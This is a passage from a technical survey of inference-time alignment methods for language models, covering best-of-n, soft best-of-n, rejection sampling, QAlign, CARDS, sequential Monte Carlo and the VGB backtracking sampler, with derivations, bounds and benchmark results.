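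| 64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 3.17 | 2.79 |

The KL formula in the table is the one that researchers commonly quote for the distance between best-of-n and the base model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, p) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The derivation replaces each answer's score with its rank $u$, the share of the base model's answers that score no higher. If each answer is very improbable, the ranks of answers sampled from the base model spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest of $n$ ranks has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

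Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large $n$ gets, selection can at most return the better output every time, which gives a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For $n = 64$ and answers no likelier than one in a million, the error is at most about 0.008. So the formula is reliable for paragraphs of prose but can be badly wrong for yes-or-no questions.

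Returns diminish quickly as the number of drafts $n$ grows. Quadrupling $n$ takes four times the computation and raises the value of the KL formula by less than 1.39. The selected answer outscores a single fresh draft in at most $n/(n+1)$ of comparisons, which is 80% for 4 drafts, 94% for 16 and 98% for 64. These scores come from the reward model, and the answer's true quality can fall when $n$ is very large.

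### Coverage

Best-of-n can return only what the base model writes. If good answers make up 1% of its output, 64 drafts include at least one 47% of the time. If they make up 0.1%, 64 drafts include one only 6% of the time, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 drafts. This is why picking the best of several GPT-2 passages did little for topic control in PPLM's tests.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call this property coverage and measure it with

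$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the distribution the system would like to match. If $\pi^*$ is the base model restricted to good answers, and those have total probability $q$, then $C = 1/q$. Best-of-n needs a number of drafts roughly proportional to $C$ to compete with $\pi^*$.

Poor coverage also makes an imperfect reward model more harmful. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers is $\varepsilon$, then for any selection method, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the method's expected true reward is at least $\tfrac14 \varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ below that of $\pi^*$. With an error of 0.01 and good answers at one in a thousand, this bound is about 0.08, eight times the error. Extra computation doesn't help, because an error that is small on average can still be large on the rare answers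 that matter.

### Softening the choice

Best-of-n also has a somewhat higher KL divergence than its reward requires. In the four-answer example, the best of 10 has an average reward of 2.69 and a KL divergence of 1.30. The tilted distribution at β = 1 has a slightly higher average reward, 2.71, with a KL divergence of 1.07.

Soft best-of-n fixes this by drawing the winner at random. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines it as drawing $n$ answers as before and then returning answer $i$ with probability

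$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{r(x,y_j)/\beta}}$$

As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as β grows, it becomes a random pick from the drafts. For any fixed β, the output approaches the tilted distribution as $n$ increases:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\beta \,\|\, \pi_{n,\beta}) \le \log\!\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{n}\right)$$

CV is the standard deviation of the potential $e^{r/\beta}$ across the base model's answers, divided by the potential's mean. In the four-answer example at β = 1, $\mathrm{CV}^2$ is about 5, so the bound is 0.27 with 16 drafts and 0.08 with 64.

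Strong steering makes the potentials far more uneven. For rewards between 0 and 1, three drafts are enough to guarantee a KL divergence below 0.1 at β = 1, but the same guarantee takes about 55,000 drafts at β = 0.1. That is a worst case, but coverage remains a problem because the random choice is still limited to the drafts.

One way to afford more drafts is to have a small model write them. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) does this and corrects the score for the difference between the two models:

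$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{large}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{small}}(y \mid x)}$$

Exponentiating $\tilde r/\beta$ replaces the small model's probability with the large one's, so the target is still the large model's tilted distribution. The large model only has to compute each draft's probability, which is faster than generating the draft. But the method is limited by how often the small model generates drafts that are likely under the target distribution.

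Khalaf and colleagues randomise the number of drafts instead. Their Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one so that there is always at least one draft, and runs ordinary best-of-n with the result. Averaging the density $n u^{n-1}$ over the random $n$ gives

$$q_\mu(u) = (\mu u + 1)\, e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

which is close to an exponential in $u$, the shape of a tilted distribution. When scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and we compare it with the tilted distribution that has the same average score, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 higher.

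That is an excellent match, though ordinary best-of-n is nearly as close on uniform scores, with an excess of about 0.02 at $n = 4$ and 0.002 at $n = 16$. The more useful difference is that $\mu$ can take any positive value, so an engineer can set an average of 2.5 drafts, and there is no separate β to tune. Converting scores to ranks satisfies the uniform-score condition for long answers, but the sampler then approximates a distribution tilted by rank instead of by raw score.

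Theorists have also found that best-of-n and the tilted distribution become close as answers get longer. The first such result assumed that a model picks every token independently, which no language model does. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend it to Markovian sequences, in which each token can depend on recent ones. The extended result still describes only the limit as answers grow longer, and it doesn't make generating the required number of drafts practical.

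### Rejection sampling

Soft best-of-n is approximate for any finite $n$. Rejection sampling is exact, because it keeps drawing until it accepts a draft, with acceptance probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$. The average number of drafts per accepted answer is the largest potential divided by the average one:

$$\frac{e^{r_{\max}/\beta}}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

At β = 0.5, the four-answer example needs about 19 drafts. If D were a hundred times rarer, with a probability of 0.0005, and A gained the probability D lost, the sampler would need about 240. The largest potential would be unchanged, but the average would fall sharply because D had supplied most of it. Huang and colleagues put the general requirement on the order of $e^{R/\beta}$ drafts when rewards run from 0 to $R$, which is about 22,000 for $R = 1$ and β = 0.1.

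The highest possible reward is usually unknown, so practical versions guess a ceiling. If the guess is too high, the sampler rejects more drafts than necessary. If it is too low, the sampler accepts every draft that scores above it and no longer favors the higher-scoring ones among them, which is equivalent to clipping the score at the ceiling. With a ceiling of 2 in the example at β = 1, the sampler needs fewer than three drafts on average, but D's share drops from 0.53 to 0.13.

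### Revising one answer over and over

All of these methods start every draft from scratch, so a promising answer does nothing to help the next one. QAlign, Faria and Smith's method, keeps one current answer and revises it repeatedly, using the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard technique from statistics. It starts with an ordinary draft and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a position in the current answer $y$ at random, with every position equally likely.
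2. Delete everything from that position on, and let the base model write a new ending. Call the result $y'$.
3. Score $y'$ and replace $y$ with it, with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; e^{(r(x,y') - r(x,y))/\beta}\, \frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of $y$ in tokens. If the sampler rejects the revision, it keeps the current answer and counts it again as a sample.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the current answer has 100 tokens and a reward of 2.0. The sampler cuts it after token 40, and the base model writes 80 new tokens, for a total of 120. The new answer's reward is 1.5. The reward factor is $e^{-0.5/0.5} = 0.37$, the length factor is 100/120, and their product is 0.31. The sampler therefore accepts the worse answer about three times in ten. For a move from the worse answer back to the better one, the product would be 3.26, so the sampler would always accept the move.

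Unlike a hill climb, the rule accepts some worse answers. It balances the moves between each pair of answers so that, in the long run, the chain visits each one as often as the tilted distribution requires. The length factor corrects for the choice of cut, since any given position is less likely to be picked in a longer answer. The base model's probabilities don't appear in the rule because the base model writes the new ending, and so already proposes each ending in proportion to its prior probability. QAlign therefore works with a proprietary model, as long as the model can continue a given prefix.

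Faria and Smith tested it on an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, before its preference training. Each method used 1,024 samples per question. Weighted voting gives each draft's final answer $e^{r/\beta}$ votes. The last column uses a version of the model that had been trained on preferences. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Test | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | Preference-trained model, majority vote |
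|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

QAlign also chooses its final answer by a vote, taken over the samples in the chain, so part of its large lead over best-of-n comes from voting instead of picking the single highest-scoring answer. The weighted vote is the fairer comparison because it aims at the same tilted distribution with the same reward model, but takes its drafts straight from the base model. QAlign beat it by 8 points on average. QAlign also had a higher average than the preference-trained model because of its results on two of the five tests. It was marginally behind on the other three.

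That experiment used a general reward model. With one trained specifically on grade-school maths, best-of-n was more accurate than QAlign for a while, but then became less accurate. When the test problems had altered numbers and irrelevant clauses, which made the maths reward model less reliable, QAlign only matched a plain majority vote.

The chain explores slowly because a late cut leaves most of the answer unchanged, and only an early cut can change the opening. In a 200-token answer, one cut in twenty falls within the first ten tokens. Faria and Smith tuned β so that the sampler accepted about half of all revisions, which would mean a new opening roughly every 40 steps. The steps also have to run one after another, while best-of-n can generate its drafts in parallel. A β chosen for its acceptance rate may not give the best answers.

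*Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (2026) applies the same idea to models that take images as input, revising block by block to reduce the computation needed for long answers. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) had earlier applied a version of it to hard constraints. It starts from an answer produced by masking, which already obeys the grammar, and uses the cut-and-regenerate chain to move it towards the base model's true conditional distribution. This chain can stop at any point and still return a valid answer. When the chain uses a reward model instead, stopping early only weakens the steering.

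### Choosing block by block

A sampler can also choose among continuations every sentence or so. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes the basic version, blockwise best-of-n. The base model writes several continuations of a fixed length, the sampler keeps the one that a prefix scorer rates highest, and the process repeats from there. This method is close to token-level steering when each block is one token, and is ordinary best-of-n when a block is as long as the answer.

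*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* includes a simplified model that explains why shorter blocks need so much less sampling. Suppose each token is independently good or bad, and an answer's reward is its share of good tokens. If half of all tokens are good, drawing two candidates for each token and keeping the better one raises the share to 75%, whatever the answer's length. Without this selection, nearly all long drafts have a share close to 50%. The chance that a 100-token draft has at least 75 good tokens is about one in 3.5 million, so finding one by best-of-n takes millions of drafts. In real text, tokens aren't independent and rewards aren't additive, as the paper acknowledges, but long answers do tend to mix better and worse parts.

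Tests with language models also show savings, but on a smaller scale. Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise selection generally reaches a similar balance of reward and KL divergence with about a tenth of the candidates. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) scored each answer on several objectives and recorded the lowest score. By that measure, choosing among 4 candidates every 16 tokens beat choosing among 16 complete answers of 256 tokens.

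Shorter blocks need more calls to the scorer, and they bring back the problem of judging unfinished text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, try to cut the text where an ordinary reward model can still judge it. Their method, CARDS, ends a segment when the base model becomes unsure of the next token, which often happens at the start of a new phrase or idea. It then accepts the segment with probability

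$$\min\left\{1,\; e^{(r(x,\, y_{\le t}) - \tau_t)/\beta}\right\}$$

and otherwise writes the segment again. The threshold $\tau_t$ starts a little above the prompt's own score and rises towards a target, because longer prefixes tend to score higher.

The table gives the cost per answer on a set of dialogue prompts, with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model writing up to 128 tokens.

| Method | Base model calls | Reward model calls | Minutes per 100 answers |
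|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 | 2,560 | 20 | 235 |
| Rejection sampling on whole answers | 2,554 | 20 | 224 |
| Token-level steering (RAD, ARGS) | 128 | 5,120 | 239 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 76 |

CARDS took about a third as long as the other methods, but its segments end at different points in different answers, which makes it harder to process many prompts in one batch.

GPT-4 also rated CARDS answers higher, at 6.28 out of 10 against 5.80 for best-of-n and 5.26 for the unsteered model. With Mistral 7B as the base model, the reward score rose from 7.6 under best-of-n to 12.5 under CARDS, but GPT-4's rating rose only from 7.45 to 7.65, so most of the extra reward evidently came from features that didn't improve GPT-4's rating.

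Li and colleagues argue that ordinary reward models stay accurate on prefixes that end at these natural boundaries. In their tests, cutting there kept accuracy closer to that on full answers than cutting at fixed lengths did. Nikulkov's near-chance results on half answers are consistent with this, because those answers were cut at the midpoint wherever it fell. But a score that is accurate for the text so far doesn't predict how good the full answer will be, so CARDS can keep a polished opening that leads to a poor answer.

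### Voting among steered answers

For questions with a definite answer, a system can steer several attempts and then take a vote among their final answers. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with two learned scores for each reasoning step. $V$ estimates the probability that the step is correct, and $Q$ estimates the probability that the solution will reach the right answer from there. The method uses both because a step that only restates the problem is correct but makes no progress.

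The base model proposes a step, and the sampler accepts it with probability $(VQ)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. At $\alpha = 10$, the sampler accepts a step with $V = 0.98$ and $Q = 0.95$ about half the time, and a step with $V = 0.9$ and $Q = 0.8$ only 4% of the time. After five rejections, it draws one of the five rejected steps at random, with higher-scoring steps more likely to be drawn. It builds five solutions independently and returns the most common final answer.

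Fadeeva and colleagues tested a small maths model, Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, on five sets of questions in maths, science, common sense and logic.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 47.9% | 587 |
| Majority vote of 25 | 56.2% | 14,778 |
| Vote of 25, weighted by the verifier | 59.4% | 14,791 |
| Beam search guided by $Q$, then a vote | 60.7% | 12,639 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, α = 10 | 63.1% | 15,179 |

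Beam search always keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions. When it used $V$ alone and returned its top solution, its accuracy was 46.0%, lower than that of a single unsteered answer. Random acceptance seems to protect against this kind of failure. When Fadeeva and colleagues added noise to the learned scores, their method lost less accuracy than beam search did, most clearly on the science questions. These tests used only 100 questions per set, however.

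In theory, accepted steps follow the tilted distribution exactly if the two scores are right. But the sampler ran out of proposals on 46% of steps at $\alpha = 1$, and on up to 71% at $\alpha = 20$, so in practice the rule for choosing among rejected steps determined many of the steps. The token counts also leave out the verifiers, which are several times larger than the model they guide. With the verifiers included, the method used an estimated 6.5 times the computation of a plain majority vote of 25.

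Voting is harder to apply to the open-ended requests for which reward models are most needed, because two good replies rarely match word for word. On IFEval, a test of following written instructions, Faria and Smith instead chose the reply that shared the most words with the others. This method reached 75.4% accuracy with QAlign's samples and 72.6% with the base model's drafts. Weighting the base model's drafts by reward lowered their accuracy to 49.5%.

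## Steering many partial answers at once, and backtracking

Reweighting one token at a time can't undo a choice, and choosing among finished answers wastes most of what the base model writes. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) reduces both problems by extending several prefixes together and shifting computation to those that score well. Keeping many prefixes helps because a learned scorer can underrate a good one, which SMC may then drop. VGB keeps a single prefix but can backtrack by deleting tokens from it.

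### Extend, weigh and resample

Let $K$ be the number of particles and $\hat V$ a learned prefix scorer that estimates the value function. SMC repeats three steps:

1. Extend every particle by a token, or by a block of tokens, drawn from the base model.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by the ratio of its new score to its old one:

$$w = \frac{\hat V(x, y_{\le t})}{\hat V(x, y_{<t})}$$

3. If the weights have become too uneven, resample. The sampler draws $K$ particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and sets every weight back to 1.

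When an answer is complete, its actual potential $\phi(x,y)$ replaces the estimate in the numerator. The sampler then returns one particle, drawn in proportion to its weight.

Because the weight is a ratio, each step counts only how the latest text changed the score. Over a whole answer, the ratios multiply to the answer's potential divided by the score of the empty prefix, which is the same for every particle. SMC without resampling is therefore soft best-of-n. Resampling lets the sampler make part of the choice before generating the rest of the text.

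In the four-answer example at β = 1, suppose the scores are exact and two of the four particles take each opening. The opening that leads to A gets a weight of 1/5.15, or 0.19, and the second opening gets 9.3/5.15, or 1.81. On average, resampling gives the second opening 90% of the places, which matches its probability under the tilted distribution. After that opening, a particle that ends in B gets a weight of 0.29, one that ends in C gets 0.79, and one that ends in D gets 5.9, because D is worth almost six times the opening's average outcome.

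The usual trigger for resampling is the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals $K$, the number of particles, when all weights are equal, and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Suppose four particles have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 3.3. The weights sum to 4 and their squares to 11.1, so the effective sample size is 16/11.1, or about 1.4. A sampler that resamples when this falls below half the number of particles would resample here. The last particle has 82.5% of the weight, so it gets 3.3 of the four copies on average, and the other three particles get 0.7 between them.

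The number of copies is random. If the sampler fills each of the four places independently, the last particle has a 46% chance of taking all of them. Systematic resampling, a common scheme that spaces the draws evenly, gives it three or four copies. Resampling when the weights are nearly equal loses particles at random for no benefit. With four equal weights and independent draws, each particle has a 32% chance of disappearing.

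### When one prefix takes over

Now suppose the weight of 3.3 is a mistake and should have been 0.3. The opening might be polished but rest on a false claim that the scorer misses. After resampling, most or all of the particles begin with that opening. A few sentences later, the problem becomes visible and the scores drop. If every particle has that opening, the sampler has already discarded the better ones, and all the weights drop together. Resampling compares particles only with one another, so a shared drop has no effect.

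If some other prefixes survive, the sampler can recover from overrating one. The inflated score is in the denominator of the next ratio, so the prefix's weight falls when its score does. Zhao and colleagues point out that the final target doesn't depend on the intermediate scores, because the last step uses the actual potential. With enough particles, even a poor scorer leads to the right distribution, as long as it never gives a good prefix a score of zero. A better scorer reduces the number of particles needed.

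Multiplying together the average weights from each step, and then multiplying by the score of the empty prefix, gives an unbiased estimate of the normalising sum $Z_\beta(x)$. A run that collapsed onto an overrated opening tends to end with a low estimate. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts a run with a probability proportional to its estimate, and otherwise starts again. If every score is within a constant factor of the true value, the error with this method shrinks exponentially as particles are added, whereas ordinary SMC is only guaranteed a slower, polynomial improvement.

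### Using the scorer to draw tokens as well

In the basic version, the base model draws blindly and the scorer acts afterwards. If the scorer can rate the whole vocabulary in one pass, the sampler can also use it to draw each token, as in token-by-token reweighting. The weight for a step then becomes

$$w = \frac{\sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\hat V(x, y_{<t}, v)}{\hat V(x, y_{<t})}$$

Token-by-token reweighting leaves exactly this factor uncancelled when scores are inconsistent. SMC in this form runs the reweighting loop several times in parallel and corrects for the inconsistency. If the scores are consistent, these weights are all 1 and no resampling is needed.

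Zhao and colleagues tested both versions, which they call twisted SMC, on an event chosen to be rare. A 33-million-parameter story model continued the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a", and the target was stories that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of drafts. Drawing whole stories from the base model and weighting them at the end generally produced no such stories.

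With learned scores, SMC came close to the exact target even when the base model drew the tokens, but it needed many particles. Drawing tokens with the scorer came equally close with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling then made no difference. This fits the formula, since a scorer trained for a single prompt and a short text can be nearly consistent. Resampling only when the effective sample size dropped worked about as well as resampling at every step.

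### SMC against best-of-n on maths problems

For reasoning tasks, each particle is a partial solution, and a process reward model scores it. Puri and colleagues took this approach in 2025 and, as Golowich and colleagues report, found that it usually beat best-of-n on average. SMC can still do worse on some problems when its average is better, so Golowich and colleagues ran both methods 100 times on every problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style questions. A small Qwen2.5 model wrote the solutions, and a process reward model with seven billion parameters scored them. SMC used 32 particles, and best-of-n used 32 drafts.

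SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-n on the vast majority of problems. The pattern was similar on AIME 2024 and 2025, two sets of harder competition questions. Both methods returned the finished solution with the highest score, so SMC was searching for one good answer rather than sampling from the tilted distribution. Using equal numbers of particles and drafts also doesn't make the computation equal, because SMC calls the scorer throughout and best-of-n calls it only at the end. A more accurate scorer didn't reliably produce more correct answers.

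### Looking ahead and rewriting copies

The sampler in *Sampling for Quality* tries to prevent early mistakes without training a value function. Its target multiplies in a reward after every block of text, so the simplest weight for a block is its reward. This weight reflects only the particle's text so far. The correct weight also depends on future rewards, which the sampler can estimate by generating continuations with the base model.

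Doing this for every particle would take too much computation, so the system looks ahead only where it has made copies:

1. Extend 16 particles by one block each and weight them by the reward.
2. When the effective sample size falls below a threshold, resample.
3. Among the copies, find those with a low reward and propose a new last block for each.
4. Write two continuations from the old version and two from the new one, and use their rewards to estimate what each version is worth.
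5. Accept or reject the new block with a Metropolis-Hastings rule like the one in QAlign, and make two such attempts per copy.

Rejuvenation makes identical particles different again by rewriting only their latest block, so it can't repair a bad opening from several blocks earlier. The particles follow the low-temperature distribution and the rewriting rule follows the slightly different power distribution, so the final answers match neither exactly.

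On maths and science questions, the rewards came from process reward models. Each block had 512 tokens, so the limit of 3,072 tokens allowed only six blocks. The table gives accuracies in per cent. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, and here the model was trained on maths.

| Test and model | Base model | Low temperature | SMC, reward so far only | SMC with lookahead and rewriting | GRPO |
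|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 71.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| MATH500, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 36.2 | 36.6 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 49.2 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.8 | 30.3 | 32.3 | 38.4 | 35.4 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.4 | 42.4 | 39.9 |
| GPQA, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 33.3 | 43.0 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 33.3 |

The full method beat plain SMC in every row, by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points. *Sampling for Quality* attributes this to the lookahead, but plain SMC lacked both the lookahead and the rewriting, so the comparison can't separate their effects. GRPO did slightly better than the full method in one row, as did lowering the temperature in another.

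The largest gains came on HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, where accuracy rose from 78.7% with plain SMC to 87.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.8% to 78.1% for DeepSeek-Math-7B. But the reward for this task came from running unit tests, with a small bonus for valid syntax, and HumanEval also grades programs by running unit tests. On a subset of 82 problems, plain SMC stopped improving at 73% after 16 particles, while the full method kept improving and reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per problem. With a fallible reward model, a search that long could also find answers that the reward model overrates.

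### Steering by the model's own confidence

Many tasks have no process reward model. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, replace the score with the base model's own uncertainty. Their intrinsic particle filtering starts from the weight

$$w = e^{-\text{entropy}}$$

where the entropy is that of the recent next-token distributions. A particle gets more copies when the base model has been confident about what to write. Raw entropies can differ so much that one particle takes over, so the system first standardises them across the particles. The effect resembles sharpening the base model, since both favour text the model finds predictable.

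Giannone and colleagues tested this on the hardest quarter of the AIME problems from each of three years, using a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters. Each run extended 16 particles in steps of 128 tokens and resampled at about a fifth of the steps. The baseline was 16 independent solutions. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over ten runs.

| AIME year | One solution, independent | One solution, filtered | Majority vote, independent | Majority vote, filtered |
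|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 17.0 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| 2025 | 4.9 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 2026 | 5.6 | 14.7 | 3.6 | 17.9 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so each row is based on seven or eight problems. Results also varied widely between runs. For 2026, the accuracy of a single filtered solution ranged from 4.9% to 26.3%.

The method also worked on open-ended medical questions, which are closer to what reward models are usually used for. On 100 questions from HealthBench-Hard, which grades replies against criteria written by doctors, filtering raised the average score by 8.7%, to 0.411. Picking the most confident of the finished replies lowered it by 1.5%. Giannone and colleagues explain that a confident reply doesn't necessarily meet all the criteria. The judge was a larger model from the same family as the one that wrote the replies, which may have affected the scores.

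Confidence is a poor substitute for a preference, because a model can be confident in an answer that is wrong or rude. The weights are also heuristic, by the paper's own account, and no final reward corrects them. A variant called particle distillation adds outside information by giving a second copy of the model a hint. It blends the two copies' predictions early in the answer and later favours particles on which they agree. With hints from a larger model, this raised the accuracy of a single solution on all the AIME 2026 problems from 50.1% to 62.5%. In the medical test, the hint was the grading criteria, which a deployed system wouldn't normally have.

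### How many particles are enough?

Golowich and colleagues prove a general bound. If an answer takes $H$ steps, each of which can be a token or a block, the total variation distance between SMC's output and the tilted distribution is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\, C_{\text{act}}\,(C_{\chi^2} + 1)}{K}}$$

The constant $C_{\text{act}}$ is the largest factor by which one step can raise a prefix's true value. It is small when answers improve gradually and large when a good answer depends on one improbable step, which few particles will take by chance.

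$C_{\chi^2}$ measures the scorer's error. At each length, the scores imply a distribution over prefixes, and $C_{\chi^2}$ limits how far that distribution can be from the correct one. The distance is the average ratio of a prefix's correct probability to its implied probability, taken over correctly steered prefixes, minus 1. It is zero for a perfect scorer and large for one that badly underrates good prefixes.

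This bound requires the scorer to be accurate only on average, whereas earlier bounds of this kind required accuracy on every prefix. A refined version also allows for rare but severe errors. For example, if the scorer drastically underrates one good prefix in a thousand at each of 50 steps, this adds at most 0.05 to the distance, though extra particles won't remove it.

The bound is far too pessimistic for choosing $K$. For 64 tokens, a perfect scorer and $C_{\text{act}} = 2$, it guarantees a distance of 0.1 only with about 820,000 particles. It is more useful for showing which factors drive the error, and Golowich and colleagues tested those factors in a setting where they could compute the true values. The base model was Qwen3 0.6B with one prompt, such as a request for a scene about a dragon negotiating peace, and the target was the same model with another prompt, such as a request for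 that scene as a news article. The exact value of a prefix is then its probability under the second prompt divided by its probability under the first.

With 32 particles, the error rose as the scorer became less accurate. Even with a perfect scorer, it rose when the two prompts produced less similar text. Increasing the number of particles from 2 to 128 steadily reduced the error. SMC matched the target distribution better than best-of-n throughout, although best-of-n isn't designed to match a distribution.

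Golowich and colleagues prove that even with a perfect scorer, ordinary SMC can need a number of particles at least proportional to $\sqrt{H}$. The earlier example with tokens 0 and 1, in which steering should raise the share of 1s from 50% to about 73%, shows why. If two particles both draw 0, resampling has no 1 to copy. If both draw 1, part of the benefit is lost because there is no 0 to replace. The table shows the result of resampling after every token with exact values.

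| Particles | Share of 1s | Expected number of 1s in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 500 |
| 2 | 61.6% | 616 |
| 10 | 71.2% | 712 |
| 32 | 72.5% | 725 |
| Target | 73.1% | 731 |

The shortfall at each token is roughly proportional to $1/K$. Over $H$ tokens, the total shortfall grows roughly as $H/K$, while random variation grows only as $\sqrt{H}$, so $K$ has to grow like $\sqrt{H}$ to keep the shortfall within the random variation. With 32 particles, the output is about 6 ones short in 1,000 tokens, well within the typical variation of 14. In 10,000 tokens it is about 58 short, which exceeds the typical variation of 44.

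This happens because SMC compares each particle with the other particles. A modified algorithm, SMC with rejection sampling, compares it with a fixed standard. The algorithm picks an existing prefix at random, extends it, and accepts the result with probability proportional to the ratio of the new score to the old, repeating until it has $K$ new prefixes. One particle is enough if the scorer is perfect, and a constant number suffices at any length if the scorer's errors are small, of order $1/H$.

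Zhu and Lu measure the scorer differently, by its one-step inconsistency, also called the Bellman error. A scorer has inconsistency $\varepsilon$ if every score is within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the average score one step later. They prove that in the worst case, any sampler that can only draw from the base model and query the scorer takes time of at least order

$$(1+\varepsilon)^{2H/3}$$

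For 200 steps, this expression is about 330,000 when the inconsistency is 10% and about 2 when it is 0.5%, or $1/H$. If the inconsistency is of order $1/H$, the expression stays below a constant however long the answer is. If the score also never changes by more than a fixed factor in one step, SMC gets within a distance $\delta$ of the target in time proportional to $H^2/\delta$. The time needed to steer well therefore goes from exponential in the answer's length to polynomial.

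A scorer can be usable without meeting this condition. The required compute grows exponentially when inconsistencies compound, making early scores wrong by an enormous factor. This can happen when each score is trained to match the next one. In the example where a scorer overrates every prefix ending in "a" by 10%, the inconsistency is about 5% at every step and doesn't shrink with length. But no score is wrong by more than 10%, so the bound of Golowich and colleagues still gives a polynomial amount of compute.

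### VGB: a sampler that can delete

SMC drops a bad prefix only if it has a better one to copy. VGB, the backtracking sampler from Rohatgi and colleagues, needs only one prefix because it can shorten it. The algorithm is a random walk. At each step it does nothing with probability 1/2, a pause that the mathematical analysis requires. Otherwise it chooses among these moves at random, in proportion to their weights:

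| Move | Weight |
|---|---|
| Delete the last token | $\hat V(x, y_{\le t})$ |
| Append token $v$ | $p(v \mid x, y_{\le t})\,\hat V(x, y_{\le t}, v)$ |

The walk can only append at the empty prefix and only delete at full length. After a set number of steps, it returns the current text if that is a complete answer, and otherwise starts again. If the scores are consistent, the weights for appending add up to the weight for deleting, so the walk goes backwards as often as forwards.

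An error in a prefix score affects moves in both directions. If the scorer overrates a prefix by 10%, the walk is more likely to enter it, but the weight for deleting its last token is also 10% too high. To see that the two effects cancel exactly, multiply the weight of each move by the base model's probability of the prefix it starts from. Appending a token and deleting it again then both give

$$p(y_{\le t} \mid x)\,\hat V(x, y_{\le t})$$

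where $y_{\le t}$ is the longer of the two prefixes. Every link between neighbouring prefixes therefore has a single weight that applies in both directions. A standard result says that such a walk, in the long run, visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete answer has only one link, to itself without its last token. If its final score is exact, that link has weight $p(y \mid x)\,\phi(x,y)$, so complete answers appear in exactly the proportions of the tilted distribution. The scores of unfinished prefixes affect only how long the walk takes.

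Deletion also lets VGB use scores that arrive late. In the 0-and-1 example with a score delayed by one token, token-by-token reweighting gets no guidance. VGB can't tell which token to append either, but one step later it can use the score to tell whether the last token was good. Not counting pauses, it deletes a 0 about 65% of the time and a 1 only about 41%.

All this depends on the final score being exact. With a reward model, a system can always compute $e^{r/\beta}$ for a finished answer, so VGB samples correctly according to the reward model, including any mistakes the reward model makes. If the final score is only an estimate of the intended potential, running the walk longer doesn't remove the error. For that case, and for scorers that are accurate only on average, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that most answers the target favours keep at least a modest fraction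 of their proper probability, and that this fraction shrinks only in proportion to the length.

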